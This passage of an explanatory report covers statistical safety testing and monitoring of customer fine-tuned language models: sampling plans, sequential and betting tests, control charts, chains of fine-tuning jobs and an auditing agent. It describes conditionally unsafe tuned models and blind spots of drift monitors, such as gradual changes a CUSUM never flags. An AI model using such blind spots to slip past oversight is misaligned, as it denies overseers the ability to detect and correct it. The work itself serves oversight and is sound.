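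This calculation assumes the results are independent, which is reasonable if each category has its own prompts. If the provider scores the same answers in every category, failures will tend to coincide, and the false alarm rate will be between 5.1 and 41 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of categories. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent with ten categories, each category's rate can be at most 0.5 per cent. With 100 prompts per category, that means raising c from 4 to 6. The table shows how much this raises the miss rate and how many more prompts are needed to bring it back down.

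| Plan in each of ten categories | Acceptable models rejected | Chance of accepting a category at 8% | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 4) | 40.6% | 9.0% | 1,000 |
| (100, 6) | 4.0% | 30.3% | 1,000 |
| (180, 9) | 3.5% | 8.3% | 1,800 |

Without extra prompts, the correction more than triples the chance of missing a category that has gone bad. Adding 800 prompts takes little extra work if a language model labels the answers, but a lot if people do.

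A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the expected share of findings that are false. The 2026 paper *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* applies it to a related problem, in which a language model proposes ways a model's behaviour has changed and a statistical test checks each proposal on fresh answers. With ten categories and a 5 per cent level, a single category still needs a p-value of at most 0.5 per cent to count as a finding, but two categories both count if their p-values are at most 1 per cent, three if theirs are at most 1.5 per cent, and so on. The procedure therefore helps when a job has damaged several categories, but it is hardly better than Bonferroni when the damage is confined to one.

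The provider could also apply one cut-off to the total failures across all categories. This would work well for a small loss of safety spread evenly, but Qi and colleagues found that tuning on ordinary data weakened safety more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others. If the failure rate rises from 2 to 8 per cent in one of ten equal-sized categories and stays at 2 per cent in the rest, the overall rate rises only to 2.6 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would miss this increase more than 60 per cent of the time.

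Testing several models has the opposite effect from testing several categories, because each additional bad model is another chance for one to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) reports a simulation with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that released any candidate passing an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level led to a harmful release 97.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0 per cent. If a fine-tuning job has three deployable checkpoints, each with a true rate of 8 per cent, and the provider tests them separately with (100, 4), at least one passes about 25 per cent of the time. Customers who resubmit a rejected job get further chances to pass.

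### Absolute limits and comparison with the base model

All these plans set an absolute limit on the tuned model's harmful-answer rate, so they can penalise a customer for a weakness in the provider's own model. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.2 per cent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The plan (100, 4) would reject a model with that rate three times in four, even if the customer's data had changed nothing.

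The alternative is to give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts and limit the increase in harmful answers. Only prompts on which the two models differ give evidence about the change. In an invented example, the base model gives harmful answers to 40 of 400 prompts and the tuned model to 50. The tuned model answers 14 that the base model refused and refuses 4 that the base model answered. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 14 to 4 or worse would occur only 1.5 per cent of the time. If each model were instead given a separate sample of 400 prompts, a rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be unremarkable, because chance would produce a rise at least that large about 13 per cent of the time.

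This calculation is an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of faster ways to run large models, also uses McNemar's test, but to check whether an altered model changes more safety labels than the unaltered model does when it answers the same prompts again. This check is useful for providers too, because random decoding alone changes some labels. It doesn't replace comparing the directions of the changes, because a model with many changed labels may be no less safe overall.

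A statistically significant rise may still be trivial, since a large enough test will detect a rise of a tenth of a point, so the provider must also set a tolerated rise. In the example, the measured rise is 2.5 points, but the data are compatible with a rise of about 0.8 to 4.2 points. If the provider tolerates 3 points, it cannot yet tell whether the model is acceptable. It would release the model under a rule that blocks only models clearly above 3 points, but hold it back under a rule that releases only models clearly below 3 points.

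The tuned model should be compared with the original base model, even when a customer starts from a model they have already tuned. Otherwise, five successive jobs that each add 2 points would all pass a 3-point limit but add 10 points in total. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance test for updates to clinical models, notes that research on approving medical devices calls this kind of gradual decline bio-creep.

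A relative limit does not reduce harm that the base model causes. But customers can already buy the base model, so blocking an equally safe tuned version would protect few people. A relative limit seems fairer for most categories of harm, with an absolute ceiling for the most serious ones. Industrial inspectors similarly treat a defect that could injure someone more strictly than a scratch.

A provider might want to allow no failures (c = 0) for the most serious categories. But if the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable answers, a perfectly safe model would get through 100 prompts without a flag only 0.6 per cent of the time. A zero-failure rule is workable only if people check each flagged answer before it counts as a failure.

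### Who should set the tolerated rise

A buyer and a seller of fuses can negotiate an acceptable failure rate because each bears part of the risk. The seller loses money when an inspector rejects a good crate, and the buyer suffers when a bad one gets through. In fine-tuning, the customer and the provider both lose when a safe model is rejected, but much of the harm from accepting an unsafe one falls on people who have no say in the agreement, such as users of the customer's application or victims of a fraud the model helps commit, so a tolerance agreed between the provider's sales staff and the customer would probably be too generous.

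The people who decide whether the provider's base models are safe enough to release are best placed to set the acceptance threshold, since they have already had to judge how much harm is acceptable in each category. They should set it before seeing a customer's results and apply it to all comparable customers. An outside auditor or regulator could review the threshold, but the provider would have to disclose the size of its tests.

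The acceptable rise in the rate of harmful answers should depend mainly on how serious the harm is and how many more harmful answers the rise would produce. If an application receives 500 harmful requests a month, a rise of 3 percentage points means about 15 more harmful answers a month. That might be tolerable for insults but not for self-harm instructions. A separate content filter that catches most such answers would justify accepting a somewhat larger rise, but only if the provider has tested the filter on the tuned model's answers.

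Repeated runs of harmless reference jobs also show how strict a limit the provider can enforce with its present test. If their measured rates typically vary by 2 points, a tolerance of 1 point would block harmless jobs more or less at random. A 2-point rise may still be unacceptable, and if the policy requires a tighter limit, the provider has to improve the test.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed plan of 100 prompts runs all of them even when the model fails the first ten. With a sequential plan, the tester decides after each prompt whether to accept the model, reject it or continue testing. According to the international standard on sequential sampling (ISO, 2006), sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties.

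The classic method is Abraham Wald's from the 1940s. The provider again names two rates, 2 and 8 per cent, and keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at 8 per cent to how likely they are at 2 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful answer multiplies it by 0.08/0.02 = 4, and an acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. As Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* explains, the stopping limits follow from the error rates that the tester chooses in advance. For a false alarm rate α of 5 per cent and a miss rate β of 10 per cent, they are approximately

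accept if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.105

reject if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 18

A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 36 prompts. Each harmful answer adds about 22 prompts to the number needed to pass, and three in quick succession are enough to reject the model. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of 58 prompts for a model that answers harmfully 2 per cent of the time and 45 for one that does so 8 per cent of the time, compared with 98 for the fixed plan. The true averages are somewhat higher because the likelihood ratio usually overshoots the limit that ends the test. A test of a borderline model can run well past 98 prompts.

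The result of a sequential plan can depend on the order of the prompts. If a provider goes through a benchmark category by category and stops early, it has tested only the first few categories, so it should shuffle the prompts or run a separate test for each category. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that failures are independent, and it recommends counting an item with several related faults as one failure. The same applies to the simulated conversations that Microsoft uses, so a conversation with five harmful turns should count as one failure. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) similarly argues for treating a whole interaction as the unit of analysis, because each turn depends on the ones before.

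A provider cannot get the same savings by running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and with unlimited tests a false alarm becomes certain.

### The auditing test of Richter and colleagues

Wald's test in this form uses yes-or-no results and checks a model against fixed rates. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, compare two models directly and use scores between 0 and 1. Their method belongs to a family called testing by betting. The tester bets that the models differ, at odds under which no strategy can expect to make money if the difference is within the tolerance. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a larger difference. The test works as follows:

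1. The tester chooses a behaviour score, such as toxicity, a tolerance ε and a false alarm rate α.
2. Both models answer the same prompt, and the scoring tool gives the base model's answer a score b and the tuned model's answer a score b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training rewards it for giving higher numbers to the base model's scores than to the tuned model's.
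4. The betting score for this prompt is (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
5. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by each betting score in turn.
6. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the tester tries more prompts.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance allowed between the two models' score distributions. The distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network φ of the chosen kind could achieve. If the true distance is at most ε, the expected betting score is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so wealth is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the tester checks. For α = 5 per cent, this threshold is 20.

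The test typically needs hundreds of prompts, as an invented example shows. If the network distinguishes the models only slightly and wealth grows by a steady 1 per cent per prompt, wealth takes about 300 prompts to reach 20. A tolerance of 0.0038, a value Richter and colleagues use, slows the growth and raises the number to about 490.

They first tested the method with no tolerance. They tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Perspective tool scored the toxicity of the answers. Even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80 per cent of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered checkpoints needed fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model with different random seeds, false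 alarms stayed below 5 per cent, which means at most one in the 24 runs per model. With so few runs, the experiment supports the error rate much less strongly than the mathematical proof does.

Those checkpoints were trained on openly harmful data. The next experiment is closer to aggregate harm. Richter and colleagues tuned Llama3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and turning code into text, and average toxicity rose. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the original model's sampling settings, the test detected all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of the five had moved further from the original than a version of Llama3 deliberately tuned to refuse less.

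The tolerance, ε, is hard to interpret because it is not measured in percentage points. A policy that permits "3 more harmful answers per 100" does not translate directly into a value of ε. Richter and colleagues tried several reference points. The distance to the less-refusing model was 0.076, which was 20 times the distance due to sampling settings. For the more heavily altered checkpoints, the estimated distance kept growing with more data, which matters because the guarantee holds only if the true distance is within the tolerance. For one model, the test gave 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerances, which could be chance or an error in the estimated distance.

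The test also responds to changes in either direction, so it would flag a tuned model that had become less toxic. Fraser and colleagues saw harmful-answer rates fall after some jobs on OpenAI's service, so a provider would have to check the direction before blocking anything. The procedure also never declares a model acceptable. If wealth is still below 20 when the budget runs out, the test has only failed to find a convincing change. Wealth stayed below 20 in more than a fifth of the 2,000-prompt runs on the least altered Llama checkpoints.

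The guarantee limits false alarms for only one score on one stream of prompts. Polite and accurate instructions for making a weapon could get a low toxicity score. A model that behaves badly only when asked for medical advice will look unchanged if no prompt asks for it. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, and that good scores for behaviours such as deception do not yet exist. A provider can add more scores, but that brings back the many-categories problem. When each behaviour has its own tolerance, Richter and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction. With ten behaviours, wealth in each test has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 77 per cent more prompts at the same rate of growth.

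### Sequential methods from 2026

Several newer methods could fill gaps in Richter and colleagues' test, although most of their developers were measuring accuracy, not safety. The most useful addition is a way to conclude that a change is small. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update has improved a model, made it worse or left it within a tolerance. SOLD compares the old and new versions on the same prompts. Its tolerance is a simple difference in accuracy, so a provider could replace "correct" with "harmless" and state its limit in percentage points. The chance of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

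SOLD uses a judge's predictions for all prompts and asks people to label only some of them. Having people label mostly the prompts on which the judge is unsure is meant to save labour, but in simulations it required more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent. If people rarely check the prompts on which the judge is confident, each of those labels must carry a large weight, and a single one that contradicts the judge could wipe out the tester's wealth. The tester can then place only small bets, so evidence builds up slowly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit on bets when a sampling rule rarely selects some questions. Safety tests may be especially prone to this problem, because a judge will be confident that most refusals are harmless and the provider cares about the rare exceptions.

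*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed by ignoring inputs on which the old and new models give the same output. This would suit a customer's model that sorts complaints into fixed categories. It is less suitable for free text, where two refusals rarely have identical wording, and the method's guarantee does not cover measures that depend on a judge's verdict.

Other methods stop when an estimate is precise enough rather than when the evidence favours a decision. *CELEUS* (2026) stops when the confidence interval reaches a chosen width. A provider using this rule may waste prompts on a model that is clearly safe or clearly harmful, but it gets a usable estimate of the harmful-answer rate for later comparisons. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes Bayesian rules of both kinds and warns that choosing test items based on earlier results may invalidate the decision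 to stop.

When human testers find a weakness and pursue it, they choose new requests based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting test for this situation. At each step, the auditor may use everything seen so far to pick any sufficiently common type of request, and the test checks whether the model performs below a set standard on some such type. It sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because the auditor seeks out difficult cases, the results don't measure the model's average harmful-answer rate. A pass means that this auditor's search did not show the model falling below the standard. The paper shows that this is evidence of general robustness only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists.

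*PACE* (2026) uses a betting test to decide whether to accept each change proposed by AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In one experiment with a small Qwen model, accepting every apparent improvement led to about 15 changes per run, and the agent's true accuracy drifted below its starting level. The betting test accepted almost no changes, and accuracy stayed level. The experiment had only three random seeds, but it shows how accepting a series of changes that each look plausible can make a system worse.

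## Control charts over successive jobs

An acceptance rule can pass every model in a series that is slowly getting worse. A control chart, which plots results in the order they arrive, can catch such a decline. The run length is the number of points plotted before the chart signals. A good chart has a short run length after a real change and a long one when nothing has changed, since any signal then is a false alarm.

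### Three kinds of chart

Every chart needs a baseline, which is the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past results when nothing was wrong. Shewhart's chart signals when a single result falls outside the limits

μ ± 3σ

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest point. A large jump triggers an alarm immediately, but ten results in a row slightly above the mean do not. Inspectors can add rules to detect such patterns, but these rules cause many more false alarms.

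The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the deviations instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The inspector converts each result xᵢ into standard deviations from the mean, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, and calculates

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The sum starts at 0, and the chart signals a rise when the sum passes a limit h. A second sum tracks falls. Subtracting k each time keeps small random deviations from building up. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the inspector wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. A common setting is h = 5 with k = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation.

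The third chart plots an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which older results count for less and less:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

The average starts at μ. With λ = 0.2, the latest result has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent, and so on. After the first few points, for which the limits are tighter, the chart signals when z leaves

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets the width of the limits.

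An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies the charts to the same 15 random values. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and then the mean rises by about 6.5. No value crosses Shewhart's limits of 35 and 65. The CUSUM climbs from 0.14 to 5.91 over the five values after the change and signals on the fifth. The moving average signals on the third value after the change.

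The result of one example could be due to chance, so the chapter also gives average run lengths. In the table below, the CUSUM has k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the moving average has λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. A CUSUM with a head start begins at h/2 instead of 0.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
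| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter as many points as Shewhart's chart and gives fewer false alarms. Shewhart's chart is slightly faster than the ordinary CUSUM for very large shifts, so inspectors often run both.

SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that the figure of 370 is 1/(2 × 0.00135), because 0.135 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond each limit. Single runs vary widely around this average, and a Shewhart chart has a 24 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in its first 100 points. A provider that plots several hundred jobs a day can expect roughly one false alarm a day, however it divides the jobs among charts.

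### Charts for one customer or for many

The simplest arrangement is one chart per customer, which works for detecting big changes. In the invented example, a customer's models failed 0 or 1 test prompts each for months and then 4 each. The first job with 4 failures would set off a Shewhart chart, because a customer who averages half a failure per job should get 4 or more only about once in 570 jobs.

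Smaller changes take too long to detect. A CUSUM needs about ten jobs on average to signal a shift of one standard deviation, which is most of a year for a customer who tunes a model every month. The provider also needs enough earlier jobs to set a baseline. Wu and Apley (2026) point out in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* that setting a limit directly from past data takes far more than 1,000 observations for a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. They get more accurate limits from less data by resampling it many times, but their examples involve streams of individual observations, not a dozen jobs.

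Assuming a bell curve reduces the data needed, but the curve fits small counts badly. Suppose a customer's models give harmful answers to 2 per cent of 100 test prompts. Shewhart's upper limit is then 6.2, so 7 or more harmful answers trigger an alarm. Under a bell curve, a false alarm above this limit would occur every 740 jobs, but the exact binomial calculation gives one about every 245.

Combining customers on one chart gives it more data points. But Shewhart designed his chart for a single production process that should keep producing the same thing, and different customers' jobs are not one process. A run of high results may only mean that several security companies happened to submit jobs in the same week.

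Grouping jobs by use removes some of this variation. If results have a standard deviation of 5 points across all customers but only 2 across legal customers, a 3-point rise in legal jobs is 0.6 standard deviations on the general chart and 1.5 on the legal one. If the groups are too narrow, though, the provider will again have to wait a year for ten data points.

### Charting the difference from an expected result

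Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgeons, because more patients die under surgeons who take the sickest ones. In 2000 Steiner and colleagues developed a CUSUM chart for surgical results that adjusts for each patient's health. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) generalises it to any stream of predicted probabilities and outcomes. The chart signals when the predicted probabilities no longer match how often the events happen.

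A provider could predict each job's result from the subject, the base model, the training method and the number of records. If eᵢ is the expected harmful-answer rate and sᵢ the usual size of the error in such predictions, the provider charts

yᵢ = (xᵢ − eᵢ)/sᵢ

in place of the earlier deviation from a common mean. The predictions don't have to be accurate for every job. They have to be right on average, and the less accurate they are, the longer the chart takes to detect a given change.

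A CUSUM can also score each answer separately, by how much more likely that answer would be if the model's rate of harmful answers had changed. To detect a doubling of the odds of a harmful answer, the chart adds log(2/(1 + p)) for each harmful answer and subtracts log(1 + p) for each acceptable one, where p is the predicted probability of harm. In an invented example, p is 2 per cent for a tutoring company's model and 20 per cent for a security company's. Four harmful answers in 100 would raise the tutoring company's sum by about 0.8 and reduce the security company's to zero, the minimum. These scores assume that the answers are independent, but they all come from one training run, so charting one result per job is safer.

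A high rate looks normal on this kind of chart if such customers have always had one, so the chart cannot replace the limit on how much worse any single model may get.

### Pooling results across customers

Once the provider has an expected value for each job, it can average the deviations from those values across all the jobs it runs in a day. For example, if it runs 50 jobs a day and the deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points, the daily average has a standard deviation of 5/√50, or about 0.7 points. If a change in the training software makes every model 1 point worse, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations for a single job but 1.4 for the daily average. Based on the run lengths above, a CUSUM would take four to ten days to detect the change.

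Pooling is useful only for changes that affect many jobs, such as faulty software or a popular public dataset that weakens refusals. One badly damaged model, 30 points above expectation, would raise the day's average by 0.6 points, which is within its ordinary variation. Only that model's own test is likely to reveal the damage.

The strongest recent evidence for pooling comes from a study in which charts of single streams mostly failed. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had models track a changing situation, such as the stock in several warehouses, over 100-turn dialogues. In some dialogues the questions became harder partway through, which lowered accuracy. Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The rule detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with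 Gemma.

The rule failed partly because it could not signal before turn 40, while in many dialogues the first change came at turn 34. A repaired version caught 14 of the 18 changes on Llama-3 70B but also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues where the difficulty had not changed. Its threshold still came from GPT-4o-mini, so a provider should set new limits for each base model.

A single dialogue also contained too little information. In simulations that began with 80 per cent accuracy, a single stream reliably revealed only drops of about 50 points or more. Pooling six dialogues lowered this minimum to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. When Şenol combined the real dialogues in groups of six, the CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change on both models. It also gave one false alarm in the four combined streams without a change, but four streams are far too few to establish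 its false alarm rate.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Pooled results can also change for harmless reasons, such as when a new type of customer arrives. A provider could allow for this by regularly recalculating the limits from recent jobs. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and recalculated limits on a small simulated group of AI agents that learned from one another while some of the correct answers changed. Limits fixed from an early period soon gave repeated false alarms as the group learned normally. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms and caught a sudden fault, but largely missed one that developed slowly.

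A lasting shift stands out only while the baseline contains results from before it. Once newer results have replaced them, the shifted level becomes the baseline. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, and they conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every gradual fault. Ready-made tools should be checked for this weakness because, according to Franck and colleagues, software for detecting drift in machine learning most often measures deviations from the average of all results so far, so a shift gradually alters the baseline it is measured against.

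A provider can avoid this trade-off when it has a reference point that should never change, such as the original base model in a chain of jobs or the provider's own test.

### Chains of jobs

When a customer keeps tuning an already tuned model, the provider can trace the chain because it trained every model in it. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured what happens when all the data is harmless. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six orders, and tested each model on 240 harmful requests. The table shows one order for Llama-3-8B.

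| Latest job | Harmful-answer rate | Change from previous model | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.8% | – | – |
| Code | 30.4% | +24.6 points | +24.6 points |
| Science questions | 34.6% | +4.2 points | +28.8 points |
| German summaries | 33.8% | −0.8 points | +27.9 points |

The last model looks slightly safer than the one before it, but it still answers almost six times as many harmful requests as the base model. All twelve chains ended up answering harmful requests at a higher rate than they started with, by 28 points on average for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The rise does not depend on mixing tasks, since three successive code jobs raised Llama's rate by 22.9 points.

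The effect of a dataset also depended on its position in the chain. Llama's rate was 10.4 per cent after it was trained on the science questions first, but the final rate averaged 47.7 per cent when they came last. A provider that finds a dataset safe for the base model therefore can't assume it is safe for every model the customer has since tuned.

Smaller steps are harder to notice. Suppose each job in a chain raises the true rate by 1.5 points, each measured rate has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the base model's rate is known precisely. The fourth model's measured rate would then average 6 points, or three standard deviations, above the base model's. A Shewhart chart that had not already signaled would do so at that job about half the time. A CUSUM of the same deviations would also have passed its limit of 5 by then if the noise averaged out.

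The choice of comparison matters much more here than the choice of chart. Comparing each model with the one before it gives an expected rise of 1.5 points every time, however long the chain becomes. Both measurements contribute noise, which raises the noise in the comparison to about 2.8 points. A CUSUM of these changes is hardly better, because with k = 0.5 it subtracts 1.4 points at every job, which cancels almost the whole rise.

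The same difficulty affects a proposal for models that keep updating their own weights while in use. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that the operator measure how much the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs have changed since the last update, and feed the result into a CUSUM. Passing a lower limit triggers 24 hours of extra testing, and passing a higher one requires a person's approval. Nagaraj suggests setting the lower limit to give one false alarm in about 250 business days.

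That run length is a sensible starting point for a provider, but Nagaraj points out a weakness in the measure: the total of the step-by-step changes can differ from the model's distance from the version someone originally approved. A model that wavers around the same behaviour can build up a large total, while one that always moves by the amount the CUSUM subtracts never triggers an alarm, wherever it ends up. The only trials so far have used a toy classifier with 24 parameters.

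*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the original model as its reference. Guo, Wu and Yiu tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Without protection, a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The last job caused the smallest drop, so comparing each model only with the one before it would have rated that job the least harmful of the five.

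Their monitor tests each new model on 200 harmful requests and triggers a short round of extra safety training if the refusal rate is more than 5 per cent below the original model's. This happened only three times in 15 jobs, because a separate restriction on the training prevented most of the damage. With both measures, the score after five jobs was 81.6. The monitor added only about 1.5 points to the score after the first three jobs, so comparison with the original model works best alongside training that does less harm.

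### Rerunning a reference job

The provider's own test can change too, and a customer may be the first to notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn requests for data analysis into step-by-step plans. A model trained on an earlier dataset had passed OpenAI's safety evaluation, but when the user reran that job with the same data, seed and settings, the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

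This is one user's report, and a result near the threshold could have changed by chance even with a fixed seed. The reply does suggest a wider fault, but it doesn't show whether the fault lay in the training, the test prompts, the judge or the cut-off.

A provider could find such faults itself by running the same reference job every day and charting the result. The job should not change, so a fixed baseline is appropriate. Two cheaper daily checks help locate the fault.

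| What the provider reruns each day | What could make the result change |
|---|---|
| The judge, on a stored set of answers | The judge |
| The whole test, on a stored tuned model | The judge, the prompts or the software that runs the model |
| Training and testing, on a fixed dataset | Any of these, or the training |

In an invented example, the reference model has a measured harmful-answer rate of 6 per cent, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 1.5 points. An update then makes the judge wrongly flag another 3 per cent of acceptable answers, which raises the measured rate by about 2.8 points. A CUSUM would take about four days on average to detect this, and a Shewhart chart about a week. With 1,000 stored answers, about 28 labels would change on the first day. A consistent judge should normally change almost none, so the provider would detect the problem that day.

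The chart should detect falls in the harmful-answer rate as well as rises, because customers complain when a test becomes too strict but have no reason to report one that has become too lenient. The reference dataset should produce a model with a moderate harmful-answer rate, since a rate of zero cannot fall. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid for a job on GPT-4o-mini, a daily run would cost about $6,400 a year.

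After an alarm, the provider also needs to know which customers' results to recheck. The point at which the CUSUM last left zero gives a rough date for the start of the shift, but it can be well off. In the textbook example, that point was the second value, six places before the real change. After a repair, the provider can restart the CUSUM with a head start. If the repair has failed and a shift of one standard deviation remains, the chart signals in about 6 days instead of 10.

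A new reference job has a short history, which makes its control limits unreliable. An estimate of σ from 30 daily results is typically off by about 13 per cent. If the estimate is too low by that much, a Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 110 days on average instead of every 370.

A newer method is meant to work with short baselines. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, adapt the betting approach that Richter and colleagues used to compare two models, so that it needs only one stream of results and a baseline sample. Before each new result, the monitor chooses a score f that it expects to be higher if something has changed. It wins or loses according to r, the new result's score minus the average score in the baseline. With b as the size of the bet, the evidence for a change is

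Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + bₜrₜ)

The monitor signals when M reaches a limit N. If the bets neither win nor lose, M grows by 1 at each point and reaches N after N points. In theory, the average run length to a false alarm is at least N when the baseline is large. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, a baseline of 30 was enough to control this run length.

The monitor can choose a new score after every result, so nobody has to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. On three real streams of text or images, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate. None of the streams came from repeating the same test, a case the study does not cover. A provider would have to give the monitor the reference model's actual answers to benefit from the method, because the monitor could learn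 little from a single daily percentage.

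## Following up flagged jobs and counting false alarms

After a failed safety test or a signal on a control chart, the provider still doesn't know the cause. The customer may have meant harm, the customer's honest data may happen to weaken refusals, or the judge may have misclassified the answers. Finding the cause takes more work than running the test, so a provider will usually investigate only some of its jobs.

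### Double sampling

Double sampling is a standard way for manufacturers to test doubtful lots more thoroughly. The inspector tests a small sample and stops if the result is clearly good or clearly bad. Otherwise, the inspector takes another sample and bases the decision on both samples combined.

A provider could run 60 test prompts, accept the model if at most 1 answer is harmful, and reject it if 5 or more are. With 2, 3 or 4 harmful answers, it would run another 60 prompts and accept the model if the total across both runs is at most 5. This plan rejects 3.3 per cent of models whose true harmful-answer rate is 2 per cent, and accepts 9.5 per cent of models whose rate is 8 per cent. That is about as good as the plan (100, 4), which runs 100 prompts and accepts at most 4 harmful answers, but a model with a 2 per cent rate needs only 80 prompts on average.

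The follow-up can also be a different kind of inspection, as when a factory checks every part with a simple gauge and sends the doubtful ones to a laboratory. A fine-tuning provider could screen every job with data scores and a standard safety test, then send the doubtful ones to an investigator, human or AI, who reads the file, guesses what it teaches and tests that guess on the model.

### An agent that audits the whole job

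Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an investigator from Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. It is an agent, meaning that it can use software tools and choose each step in light of the last result. It has access to the training data, the base model and the tuned model. With its six tools it can:

- read individual records
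- get a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model writes after reading it in chunks of 100 records
- send the same prompt to both models
- run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions as a benchmark
- run that benchmark with altered prompts
- write and run Python code

The altered benchmark matters because some tuned models behave safely until a prompt resembles their training data. One model in the study answered 10 per cent of the harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message) and 84 per cent under the system prompt from its training data. The developers of a fixed benchmark can't anticipate such conditions, but the agent can find them in the training file.

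The agent ends by writing a report and giving a risk score from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, scores of 0 to 2 are only for models that behave safely throughout, and 9 to 10 are for severe, systematic failures. The agent has to consider whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be useful, and whether the problem extends beyond one subject. The provider decides which score counts as an alarm.

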